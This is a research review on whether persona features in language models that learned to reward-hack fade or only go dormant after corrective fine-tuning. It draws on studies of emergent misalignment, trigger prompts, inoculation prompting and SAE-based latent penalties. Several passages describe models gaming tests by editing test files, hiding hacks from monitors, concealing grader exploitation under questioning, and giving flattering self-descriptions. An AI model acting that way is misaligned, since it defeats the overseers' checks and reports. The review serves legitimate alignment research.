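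The toxic persona latent is not specific to reward hacking. It rose more in models trained on bad advice or insecure code, none of which had learned to exploit a grader, than in models trained to reward hack. A developer who knows that a model's only bad training was on hackable tasks can rule out some of these other causes. Comparing the model with a second one trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader would help rule out others, such as the effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

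The developer should therefore compare the hacking model with its twin before starting corrective fine-tuning, on both coding tasks and general questions. A persona feature is worth tracking afterward only if it is clearly higher in the hacking model. Otherwise, it would be low after correction even if the model were still disposed to hack, so the developer should look for a different feature.

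## Behaviour and features after corrective fine-tuning

After finding a persona feature that clearly rose during hack training, the developer trains the model on good examples and checks whether the feature falls. Researchers have trained emergently misaligned models on good examples, and in one case they also measured persona features during that training. Those models had become misaligned by learning from insecure code or bad advice, so their recovery is evidence about reward hacking only by analogy.

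### How quickly GPT-4o recovered

Wang and colleagues started from the GPT-4o model that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made broadly misaligned. They trained one copy on secure code, which comes from the same domain as the bad examples, and another on correct health advice, which doesn't. After 35 training steps with four examples each, the misalignment score was 0.1% for the secure-code copy and 0.5% for the health-advice copy. They call this recovery emergent re-alignment.

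The paper is inconsistent about how many examples the correction took. Its text gives 120 for secure code, its summary table gives 200, and 35 steps of four examples each would make 140. All three are a small fraction of the data that caused the problem.

The remaining 0.1% was a single answer, which the researchers consider an ambiguous edge case. The test therefore used roughly a thousand answers, and a model that misbehaved once in 10,000 answers would probably have scored zero.

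Wang and colleagues also tested the copy trained on secure code on a larger set of 179 prompts, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Their baseline was a model trained on secure code from the start, because any fine-tuning, good or bad, can increase some problems, such as made-up facts. Every kind of misbehaviour decreased during re-alignment, but some took much longer than 35 steps to return to the baseline, and some had not done so after 180. A developer who stopped as soon as the main score reached zero would have left some misbehaviour above the baseline.

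Wang and colleagues conclude that light fine-tuning can fix the emergent misalignment they studied, but they do not claim that it can fix every kind of misalignment.

### Reversing the training or suppressing its spread

By the end of re-alignment, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the model trained on health advice. The likely reason is that secure code answers the same kind of request as the insecure examples did, so training on it directly lowers the probability of any vulnerable lines the model would still write. Health advice contains no code, so training on it does not directly change how the model writes a database query. It can still weaken a villainous persona, since a villain would give bad health advice too.

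Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain reverses the earlier fine-tuning more effectively, while training in another domain mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment to other topics. Such suppression would be close to masking the disposition. If the same holds for reward hacking, a developer should retrain the model on honest solutions to the tasks it used to hack rather than on friendly conversation.

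Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared kinds of corrective data more strictly. He started with a model that bad medical advice had made misaligned and briefly trained a copy on each kind of data, matching the number of examples, steps and answer tokens. Corrected medical answers lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 percentage points more than generic chat did (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2). It made almost no difference whether the corrections answered the same medical questions as the bad advice or new ones, so the model seems to have learned something about medical answers in general rather than unlearned particular bad ones.

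The choice of data seems to matter less with a full second round of fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a grid of experiments in which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was fine-tuned on one of 12 misaligned datasets and then on one of 12 aligned ones. Most of the aligned datasets left misalignment low, however closely they were related to the original misaligned dataset. Results were similar for Llama and OLMo models. These findings are compatible with Epifano's if almost any good data works eventually and corrections in the right domain work sooner. But the experiments measured broad misalignment, which Wang and colleagues also removed with health advice, so they don't show that the narrow habit had gone too.

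Corrective fine-tuning can fail even on the behaviour it targets. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that most fine-tuning methods had only limited success in making misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 safe again. Retraining could also damage the model. In one Llama case, the average usefulness score fell from 77.5 to 55.8. A model that has become worse at coding may also be worse at cheating, so a developer who sees fewer hacks after such a fall should check that the model can still edit a test file and pass a hidden test.

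A change in ability could also explain some of the successful cases. Epifano cites work by Tagade and colleagues in which correct advice, general-knowledge questions and data about recognising one's own text all reversed emergent misalignment. The reversal followed the recovery of the model's capabilities, which suggests that a model may behave better partly because it can answer correctly again.

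### The toxic persona latent after re-alignment

Wang and colleagues measured SAE latents while they re-aligned the insecure-code model. The latents with the strongest effect on misalignment became less active as the model trained on correct data, and the toxic persona latent broadly followed the misalignment score. When the training data was health advice, this latent fell but stayed above its baseline level. The researchers don't mention this happening with secure code.

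This is a direct measurement of a persona feature after corrective fine-tuning. The driving features decreased, which is evidence that correction did not work only by strengthening protective features such as the helpful assistant.

The activation that remained after training on health advice is harder to interpret. The latent's retention ratio was above zero although the misalignment score was only 0.5%, so the feature had faded less completely than the behaviour. This model also still wrote more insecure code than the one re-aligned on secure code. The remaining activation could therefore reflect leftover effects of the original training, since the latent had also risen in models trained on 5% bad data before any misalignment appeared. But the insecure-code result compares only two models, and a latent for a toxic character may have little to do with careless code. Both the remaining activation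 and the insecure code could simply be due to health advice being a weaker correction.

Some of the fall may also come from milder text in the assistant's answers, which Wang and colleagues' averages can include. Measuring at the last token of the prompt, as Nghiem and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

The persona direction could remain in the model even after a complete return to baseline. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors taken from early in pre-training still steer the same traits after post-training. According to the paper, post-training mainly strengthens or weakens the expression of a persona. The strongest suppression comes during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. If extensive post-training leaves a direction usable, a few hundred corrective examples are unlikely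 to erase it. The model has stopped activating a faded feature, but other prompts or further training might activate it again.

### The missing reading for hacking models

Answering the developer's question requires measuring a persona feature in a model that first learned to reward-hack and then learned to stop. A limited search of preprints, along with Wang and colleagues' appendices, found no such measurement, though one may exist elsewhere. Wang and colleagues measured the toxic persona latent in a reward-hacking GPT-4o and, separately, in a GPT-4o that was trained on insecure code and then re-aligned. They do not report re-aligning the reward-hacking model.

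Wilhelm and colleagues come close to studying corrective fine-tuning, since they intended their SAE monitor for models that keep being fine-tuned after release. But they trained their mixed models on hacking and ordinary examples at the same time. A model that first learns to hack and is then corrected may end up in a different state, because the correction has to change behaviour the model has already learned.

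Good behaviour after correction does not show whether persona features have returned to baseline. The reward-hacking GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 0% before any correction, even though its toxic persona latent was raised, so a score of 0% after retraining would not show whether the latent had come down. A hack rate of zero would be more informative, but it could occur whether the feature had faded, gone dormant or stayed active. The insecure-code model re-aligned on health advice had near-perfect scores while a persona feature was still above baseline. Dubiński and colleagues also describe models that, after training on helpful chat, become misaligned again when given a trigger.

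Reward hacking may be harder to remove than emergent misalignment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes two reward-hacking models that were fine-tuned further on synthetic documents meant to change their beliefs. Afterwards, both still made impossible tests pass more often than comparison models that had not learned to hack. The main sign of hacking was that they edited the test file instead of the solution. Hacking can therefore survive further fine-tuning on something else, so ordinary chat training may not remove it. Training on the documents was not corrective, so the result doesn't show that hacking resists correction.

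Epifano's study includes one test on reward hacking itself, using examples from *School of Reward Hacks*. He edited the examples before training, so the test was of prevention, not correction. Replacing a quarter of the hacking answers with better ones lowered the judged hacking score by 21.0 points more than deleting the same examples did. Epifano treats the finding as unresolved because he had decided in advance to count a difference as clear only if it exceeded 21.3 points, half the total effect of the hacking data. Still, it suggests that training a model on honest answers reduces hacking more than just removing hacks from its data.

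The missing experiment would be fairly simple for OpenAI to run. The control for the hacking GPT-4o was trained on coding answers without attempted hacks, and those answers could also serve as corrective data. Researchers could train one copy of the hacking model on them and another on health advice, then compare the level of the toxic persona latent in each copy with its level in the control. They would also need to count hacks, because the misalignment score cannot fall any further.

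### Answer length and repeated retraining

*An Emergent Mirage* reports an experiment that makes the speed of re-alignment less reliable evidence about a disposition. The result weakens the inference that misalignment may always have been shallow if a few dozen examples can undo it.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the sequence in the opposite order, starting with safe advice. Every 25 steps they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a grading model scored the answers. They ran both sequences with a very small LoRA addition to the weights, and again with a much larger one.

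Misalignment rose quickly during the bad training, fell after only about 40 good examples and stayed low even when the model was trained on the risky advice again. At first, this suggested that the good training had both corrected the model and made it resistant to further bad training.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to about the same length, the re-aligned model could become misaligned again. Results were similar for medical advice. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones. Long answers may also teach the model a more thorough style that conflicts with short, reckless advice. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

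When the model was trained on shortened answers, its resistance to becoming misaligned again clearly disappeared, but it still re-aligned soon after the good data began. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, that rapid re-alignment largely disappears once answer length is controlled. Epifano's comparison, which matched the number of answer tokens, also suggests that the content of good answers has an effect separate from their length.

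In reward-hacking data, the bad and good examples could easily differ in length. A hard-coded solution may be three lines long, while an honest one needs thirty. If the developer retrains on honest solutions, some of the change may come from the model learning to write longer programs. Using honest solutions of different lengths, or padding the hacks in the original training data with harmless code, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of honesty.

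The same study also followed how the LoRA weights moved during training. If $v_t$ is a vector of these weights at step $t$, the researchers computed

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big).$$

$c_t$ is −1 when the weights move in a straight line, because the points five steps before and after then lie on opposite sides of $v_t$, and +1 when the weights turn back the way they came. Earlier work had found a sharp turn when misalignment appeared, and such a turn would be a useful internal sign of a change in disposition.

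*An Emergent Mirage* reports a turn at about step 200 of the first bad phase, but misalignment did not change at that point, and no similar turn stood out in the later phases. Instead, $c_t$ rose and fell repeatedly in both good and bad training, with larger swings each round. The internal drift therefore didn't indicate whether the model was becoming better or worse.

This is evidence against one possible internal signal, but not against persona features. An adapter's weights can move back and forth while the activation along a persona vector changes smoothly, or the other way round. Many different weight settings can produce nearly the same activations. The larger swings in later rounds suggest that a model corrected several times has not returned to its original state, which is a reason to measure features again after each round.

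### Self-descriptions after re-alignment

A developer without access to a model's activations might ask the model whether it is still inclined to misbehave. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested how well a model's answers to such questions match its behaviour. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then re-aligned each model on correct answers or secure code from the same domain.

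At each stage, they measured three things:

- **Harmful answers.** The models answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and only the most harmful of the ten answers counted.
- **Stated intentions.** The models chose between good and bad courses of action in imagined situations.
- **Self-ratings.** The models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest, in several formats.

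All scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst. The table gives averages over the three sizes.

| Measure | Trivia, misaligned | Trivia, re-aligned | Code, misaligned | Code, re-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-ratings | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Before fine-tuning, the models scored about 0.07. Their self-descriptions worsened after they were misaligned and improved after they were re-aligned, even though the prompt contained no examples of their behaviour. Across 15 models, self-ratings and harmful answers had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about itself can usefully supplement other tests.

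For a retrained model, the differences between the rows matter more than the correlation. In the trivia models, self-ratings fell by 77% during re-alignment, while harmful answers fell by only 39%. The largest trivia model recovered well, with harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The two smaller ones described themselves as much improved but still gave many harmful answers. The smallest code model was slightly more harmful after re-alignment than before (0.23 compared with 0.21). A developer who relied on self-descriptions would have been too optimistic about these smaller models.

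Harmful answers may have remained high partly because the test counted the worst of ten attempts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 5% of the time. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Averaging over all answers would make the same model look much safer than scoring the worst of ten. Both scores are valid, but the worst of ten is more useful to a developer assessing a disposition, which may show only occasionally. The same method would suit reward hacking. A developer could have the retrained model attempt each hackable task many times and count the tasks on which it hacked at least once.

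Vaugrante and colleagues point out that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection, and that a deceptive model could deliberately misreport its tendencies. If re-alignment teaches a model to sound like a good assistant, its self-description may recover before its behaviour does. The study did not examine internal features, but persona features might have the same weakness, particularly when researchers measure them on questions about the model's values.

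### Exploiting first, concealing later

A later training stage might also change which features are connected with a behaviour. In the forum post *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, independent researcher Hoffend followed four SAE features through the training of a model that learned to exploit flaws in its grader.

The model was Llama 3.3 70B, trained in three stages to have a known flaw that researchers could study. It was first trained on synthetic documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. It then learned through DPO to exploit those biases, a form of reward hacking. The last stage, a second round of behavioural training, taught it to resist questioning and so hide the exploitation rather than stop it.

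Hoffend used 3,573 pairs of responses, one concealing the behaviour and the other confessing to it. He ran the same texts through the model from each stage and subtracted a feature's average activation on the confessions from its average on the concealing responses.

| Feature | After documents | After learning to exploit | After learning to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404, linked to hiding | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
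| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634, changes direction | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two features for deflecting questions (53054 and 6725) distinguished concealment from confession only after the last stage; learning to exploit the grader had not been enough to produce this difference. Feature 33404, by contrast, was most useful before the model had learned to exploit anything, and it lost about nine-tenths of its strength during the stage in which the model learned to do so. A developer using it as a warning sign would have seen it weaken as the model got worse.

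These numbers warrant caution for several reasons. Hoffend had selected the features in an earlier analysis of the deceptive model, which probably favours features that are strong at the end of training. He averaged the activations over each response before applying the SAE, although SAEs normally work on single tokens. He also did not test whether steering with the features affects concealment. Finally, the model was reading responses without their prompts rather than writing its own, so higher values may mean only that it had become better at telling evasive text from honest text.

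The analysis matters for corrective fine-tuning mainly because it suggests that tracking a fixed list of features can be misleading. Training on honest examples gives a model no obvious reason to learn to conceal hacking. But if the developer penalises only the hacks that a monitor catches, a model could earn as much reward by hacking less visibly as by not hacking. The features found in the hacking model might then become less active while others, which nobody was measuring, became more active in their place. The developer would have a chance to notice this by searching the retrained model again for changed features, instead of reading only the ones chosen earlier.

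## Trigger tests after apparently successful correction

A retrained model can pass every ordinary test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that taught it to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and their experiments are the main behavioural evidence that a disposition can remain after correction. Their models learned from insecure code, poisonous recipes and false answers, and none learned to reward-hack, so the results apply to reward hacking only by analogy.

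### Chat training after insecure code

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They then trained separate copies on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, with answers written by GPT-4.1. They repeated each run with three random seeds and asked every model eight of Betley and colleagues' questions, 100 times each.

They asked the questions both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and put its answer in a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with programming. The template only made the conversation look more like the insecure-code data.

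Misalignment fell as the amount of chat data grew. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the system prompt. With the prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which the paper describes as ten times higher. The misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

These rates are based on few answers. Three models answering each of eight questions 100 times give 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten answers, and a rate ten times lower is about one. Ordinary GPT-4o is also an imperfect baseline, because two rounds of fine-tuning might produce a few strange answers under an unusual template even if all the data were good. A copy trained on secure code and then on the same chat data would have been better.

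The researchers replicated the finding, which makes it more convincing. Misalignment under the coding prompt also persisted in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 chat examples, and in a run that took its chat prompts from a different dataset. Other coding cues also triggered misalignment, including a note that the user was a Python programmer.

A developer could easily miss a disposition this weak. At a rate of 0.41%, 100 attempts would have only a 34% chance of revealing the problem, and the developer would need about 730 attempts for a 95% chance. But in a later round of reinforcement learning with a flawed grader, the model would produce such an answer about once in 240 attempts, which is often enough for training to strengthen the disposition.

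In Betley and colleagues' original experiments, coding cues raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate from 20% to 65%. Later correction with chat data therefore seems to have removed most of the triggered misalignment and nearly all of the untriggered misalignment.

### Mixing good and bad data

Because bad examples often enter training alongside good ones, Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code and chat in a single dataset. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

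| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Standard questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Making 10% of the data helpful chat hid almost all the misalignment on the standard questions. With only 5% insecure code in the mix, the model still gave some misaligned answers when it had to reply in a Python string.

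Mixing insecure code with other data left far more triggered misalignment than correcting the model afterwards did. The two-stage experiment used 6,000 insecure examples and 10,000 chat examples, so 37.5% of its data was insecure code. A mix with only 20% insecure code left GPT-4o with a triggered rate more than 50 times higher. The order of the data therefore seems to matter. The insecure examples in a mix may keep reinforcing the link between code and bad behaviour until training ends, whereas nothing reinforces it during later correction. The researchers did not test this explanation.

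If reward hacking works the same way, a developer should remove the hackable tasks before correction instead of adding good data to a run that still contains them. The essay *RL creates split personas* makes the stronger claim that perhaps no amount of alignment training will make a model robustly aligned while other training still rewards misbehaviour.

The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison only if the dish was fish or seafood. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. In DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on a mix of chat and bad security advice, a request to explain things to a complete beginner worked as a trigger, which few testers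 would think to try without seeing the training data.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad answers in the training data but adds to each prompt an instruction that requests or allows the bad behaviour, such as a statement that reward hacking is acceptable on these coding tasks. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Under the persona explanation, inoculation could separate hacking from a bad character, because an honest engineer might also hard-code an answer when the instructions allow it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning runs on hackable tasks, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

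This success would make persona features less useful for detecting hacking. Inoculation doesn't remove the hacks from training, so a model could learn to hack often without its persona features rising. A low reading after corrective fine-tuning would then be almost no evidence of whether the model is still disposed to hack.

Inoculation can also leave a model with triggers for misalignment. Training on the educational-insecure data, in which users ask for vulnerable code, works similarly to inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these data. When they wrapped each test question in text about preparing materials for a class, the misalignment rate rose from near zero to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this text, so the text alone did not cause the increase. In GPT-4o, the rate reached only 0.3%.

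The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, even a system prompt describing it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers. The same prompt had no such effect on ordinary GPT-4.1 or on a model trained on secure code.

A third experiment shows that triggers can be hard to guess. The training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues added an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten training runs, this almost eliminated the behaviour in tests without a system prompt, but the behaviour returned nearly every time they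 tested the model with the inoculation prompt.

Related prompts brought the behaviour back too. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying made some of the trained models call themselves Hitler up to 90% of the time and had no effect on others. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the behaviour, although it means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only close paraphrases of it triggered the behaviour.

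Triggers with the opposite meaning could be a particular problem for reward hacking. In Golechha and colleagues' prompted setting, models learned to hack while instructed not to. A developer who later tests such a model with a warning against those hacks may recreate the conditions in which it learned them, so it would be sensible to test both with and without the warning.

### Training on the model's own answers

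Reward hacking usually arises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and often reasons before answering. The insecure-code models instead learned from examples written by others. To test whether this difference matters, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers.

When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B, the inoculation prompt later triggered misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, and similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

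DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, and 3.1% of the time when the training data also included that model's reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the empty tags around it, the rate was 6.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the format or a difference in the answers themselves.

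Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that inoculation works less well for behaviour that a model already associates strongly with evil. They point to triggered rates of nearly 100% for the Hitler persona, up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for false trivia. If they are right, reward hacking should be among the easier behaviours to inoculate against, since it seems less harmful than writing insecure code. But the first rate counts how often a model says its name is Hitler, while the others count misaligned answers, so they aren't directly comparable. The team did not test reinforcement learning.

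### Agentic tasks after safety training

The closest evidence to the developer's situation comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 experiments on models that had actually learned to reward-hack. After the hacking made the models broadly misaligned, the researchers gave them safety training based on human feedback, using prompts like those in ordinary chat.

Dubiński and colleagues describe misalignment as disappearing from chat-like tests but persisting on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps instead of just answering a question. Up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some of these tests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) also cites the work as showing that later fine-tuning fixes failed to generalise beyond chat-like contexts.

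The 70% is much more than the 0.41% that chat training left in GPT-4o, although the 70% is a share of the original effect and the 0.41% is a share of answers. The 70% is also the maximum across several tests, and it measures misaligned behaviour, not the number of hacks. It therefore shows that side effects of hack training survived in agentic settings, but doesn't show directly that the models would still cheat. Still, the models had learned to hack in coding environments, which are much more like the agentic tests than like chat, so a developer could not safely assume that the hacking had gone.

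Khursheed and colleagues found a similar gap between written and agentic tasks. Before any hack training, their character-trained models hacked less than the original model on short written exercises, but about as often on SWE-bench software tasks with contradictory tests. Written exercises can therefore understate how often a model hacks when it writes code, although this result comes from character training, not correction.

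After hack training, monitors caught a smaller share of hacks by these character-trained models than by the ordinary model. If corrective fine-tuning has a similar effect, a developer who relies on a monitor could mistake better-hidden hacks for fewer hacks. Tests that contradict the task avoid much of this problem, because passing them is a strong sign of hacking.

### Hacking where grading is salient

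Grading itself may be the trigger for some hacking models. One example is the Claude Opus 4.8 model that Anthropic trained on production hacks, discussed under *RL creates split personas*. It took actions that it seemed to expect would earn a high reward, including harmful and deceptive ones, but appeared aligned when nothing suggested reward or grading. It also seemed unaware of its tendency to hack, so asking it about hacking would not have helped.

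The experiment shows that a strong tendency to hack can be almost invisible on ordinary prompts even before any correction. It doesn't show that the disposition would survive retraining, because nobody had corrected this model. If a persona feature's activation tracked the behaviour, it would be low on those prompts in both the hacking model and the retrained one. The retention ratio for ordinary prompts would then be meaningless, and the developer would have to compare the models on visibly graded tasks.

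The essay and its commenters discuss two explanations. The model may have separate characters for separate contexts, or a single character that works out what the grader wants and provides it. The essay argues that grader-pleasing does not explain many triggered behaviours well. For instance, a model trained to give a one-token answer whenever the word "banana" appears probably doesn't imagine a grader who likes such answers. One commenter, who mostly agrees, replies that reasoning about the grader seems to earn models more reward, so training may reinforce it.

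These explanations suggest measuring different features. If the model has separate characters, the activation of a rule-breaking persona feature could rise only on graded tasks. If the model instead optimizes for its grader's approval, that feature might never activate, and a feature that represents the grader would be more informative.

Another commenter thinks that the hacking persona builds up gradually as a difficult task goes badly, whereas a typical trigger switches a behaviour on at once. This fits the rise in task badness before Qwen cheated. If the commenter is right, a short prompt with an editable test file might be too weak to reactivate the disposition, and the developer would need to let the model struggle through a long task. The same commenter gives anecdotal evidence that models often answer honestly when interrupted during a hack and asked whether they are doing what they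 should.

A third commenter proposes adding impossible tests to training and penalising the model whenever it passes them. The commenter also notes the main risk, that the model might learn to hack less visibly or only in more specific conditions. This kind of corrective training could therefore make an active disposition dormant.

### Reading a feature on ordinary and trigger prompts

Most of this research measured only behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues judged their models by their answers and reported no measurements of persona features. Khursheed and colleagues also looked only at what their models wrote and did. No one in these experiments checked whether, after correction, a persona feature stayed low on ordinary prompts and rose on triggers.

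Su and colleagues came closest to such a test, with models trained to switch character. They trained the models on 500 evil answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. The models then showed almost no evil behaviour without the trigger and a sharp increase with it. Triggered behaviour and ordinary emergent misalignment involved overlapping internal representations of character. This supports the idea that a trigger can activate a persona feature, but these models had neither learned to reward-hack nor gone through corrective fine-tuning.

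Readings on ordinary prompts can't show whether a feature is dormant or has faded, however many prompts are used. A reading near the original level is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change their relative odds.

Measuring a persona feature on trigger prompts might reveal more than counting hacks. The toxic persona latent rose before GPT-4o's misalignment score did. If the latent behaves the same way after correction, measuring it on a few dozen trigger prompts might reveal a disposition that would take hundreds of attempts to detect by counting hacks.

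Averaging a persona feature's activation over trigger prompts could still hide a rise in a few answers. If the feature rose from 0.02 to 0.30 only during misaligned answers, and these made up 0.41% of all answers, the average would increase by only about 0.001. Measuring the activation for each prompt would be more useful, especially as Dubiński and colleagues found most of the remaining misalignment in answers to two questions.

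### A control that never hacked

A feature may rise on trigger prompts because the model learned during correction to react to their content. Subtracting the original model's reading doesn't remove this effect.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The researchers measured how fine-tuning shifted a model's average activation at the last token of its training prompts, then added this shift to the base model's activations while it read unrelated questions. This produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random vector. A change in how a model represents its context can therefore be enough to produce misaligned answers, and as the title says, aligned training data can be the cause.

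The developer therefore needs a control model that never learned to hack. The twin trained with a stricter grader could be that control, once it has gone through the same corrective fine-tuning. One of Golechha and colleagues' controls drifted slightly towards misalignment even without corrective fine-tuning.

If $f$ is the feature's average level, the part of the rise that the control can't explain is

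$$\Delta = \big(f^{\text{retrained}}_{\text{trigger}} - f^{\text{retrained}}_{\text{ordinary}}\big) - \big(f^{\text{control}}_{\text{trigger}} - f^{\text{control}}_{\text{ordinary}}\big).$$

The following invented figures show how much the result depends on the control.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Trigger prompts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Control that reacts strongly to the prompts | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
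| Control that barely reacts | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With the strongly reacting control, $\Delta$ is only 0.05, and most of what looks like a dormant feature is a response to the prompts. With the other control, $\Delta$ is 0.21, and the model's history of hacking is a much more likely cause. The retention ratio would be the same in both cases because it doesn't use the control.

A large $\Delta$ would still not prove that the model is disposed to hack, since the retrained model may detect familiar opportunities to hack more readily than the control does but not exploit them. To find out whether the feature contributes to hacking, the developer has to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

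## Experiments that block or remove persona features

Weaker activation of a persona feature after corrective fine-tuning is reassuring only if the reward hacking depended on that feature. Steering experiments showed that the toxic persona latent can cause misalignment in GPT-4o, but other features might cause it too. To learn whether a feature is necessary, researchers have to block or remove it and check whether the behaviour persists.

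The experiments below blocked or removed persona features in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. None did so in a reward-hacking model, so their results apply to reward hacking only by analogy.

### A penalty on misalignment latents

In *BLOCK-EM* (February 2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether fine-tuning still makes a model misaligned when the training can't easily strengthen the features that drive misalignment. They ran most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice.

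They first trained a misaligned model in the ordinary way and compared it with the original using an SAE on layer 20 of 32. They searched for latents much as Wang and colleagues had, but also included those whose activation had fallen a lot. They then kept a latent only if steering the original model with it increased misalignment and steering the misaligned model the opposite way reduced it. They compared the remaining latents at the strongest steering that kept answers mostly coherent, and chose 20.

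They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the same bad advice, with a penalty added to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{advice}} + \lambda\left[\sum_{i \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_i - z_i^{0})^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_i^{0} - z_i)^2\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ in the model being trained, and $z_i^0$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. $K^+$ contains the latents that rose with misalignment, $K^-$ contains those that fell, and the bracket is an average over the answer tokens. If a latent in $K^+$ is at 0.10 in the frozen copy and 0.30 in the trained model, it adds 0.04 to the bracket. If it is at 0.05 in the trained model instead, it adds nothing. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

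Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to a separate set of general questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. With $\lambda$ at 1,000 the rate was 21%, and at 100,000 it was 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 avoided most of the incoherence and still cut misalignment from 38% to 3%. Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data. Averaged over six datasets, a strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and raised the rate of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points.

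The choice of latents mattered. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had changed most helped only partly.

The model still learned its narrow task of giving wrong advice, and its performance on that task fell by only about 4% on average across the six datasets. A model can therefore learn a narrow bad behaviour while training suppresses the features that spread it to other topics. If hard-coding test answers is similar, a hacking model could have normal readings on these features and hack as much as before. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the latents for their effect on behaviour, so some may not represent a character.

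### Why misalignment returned

Those results came from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training on the same data, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. After two passes with $\lambda$ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The researchers considered three explanations.

The SAE stayed fixed while the model's activations changed, so a latent that once tracked misalignment might now track something else. After the extra training, the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which makes a large change in the latents' meaning less likely. But good reconstruction doesn't show that each latent kept its meaning, and the researchers treat it only as a basic check.

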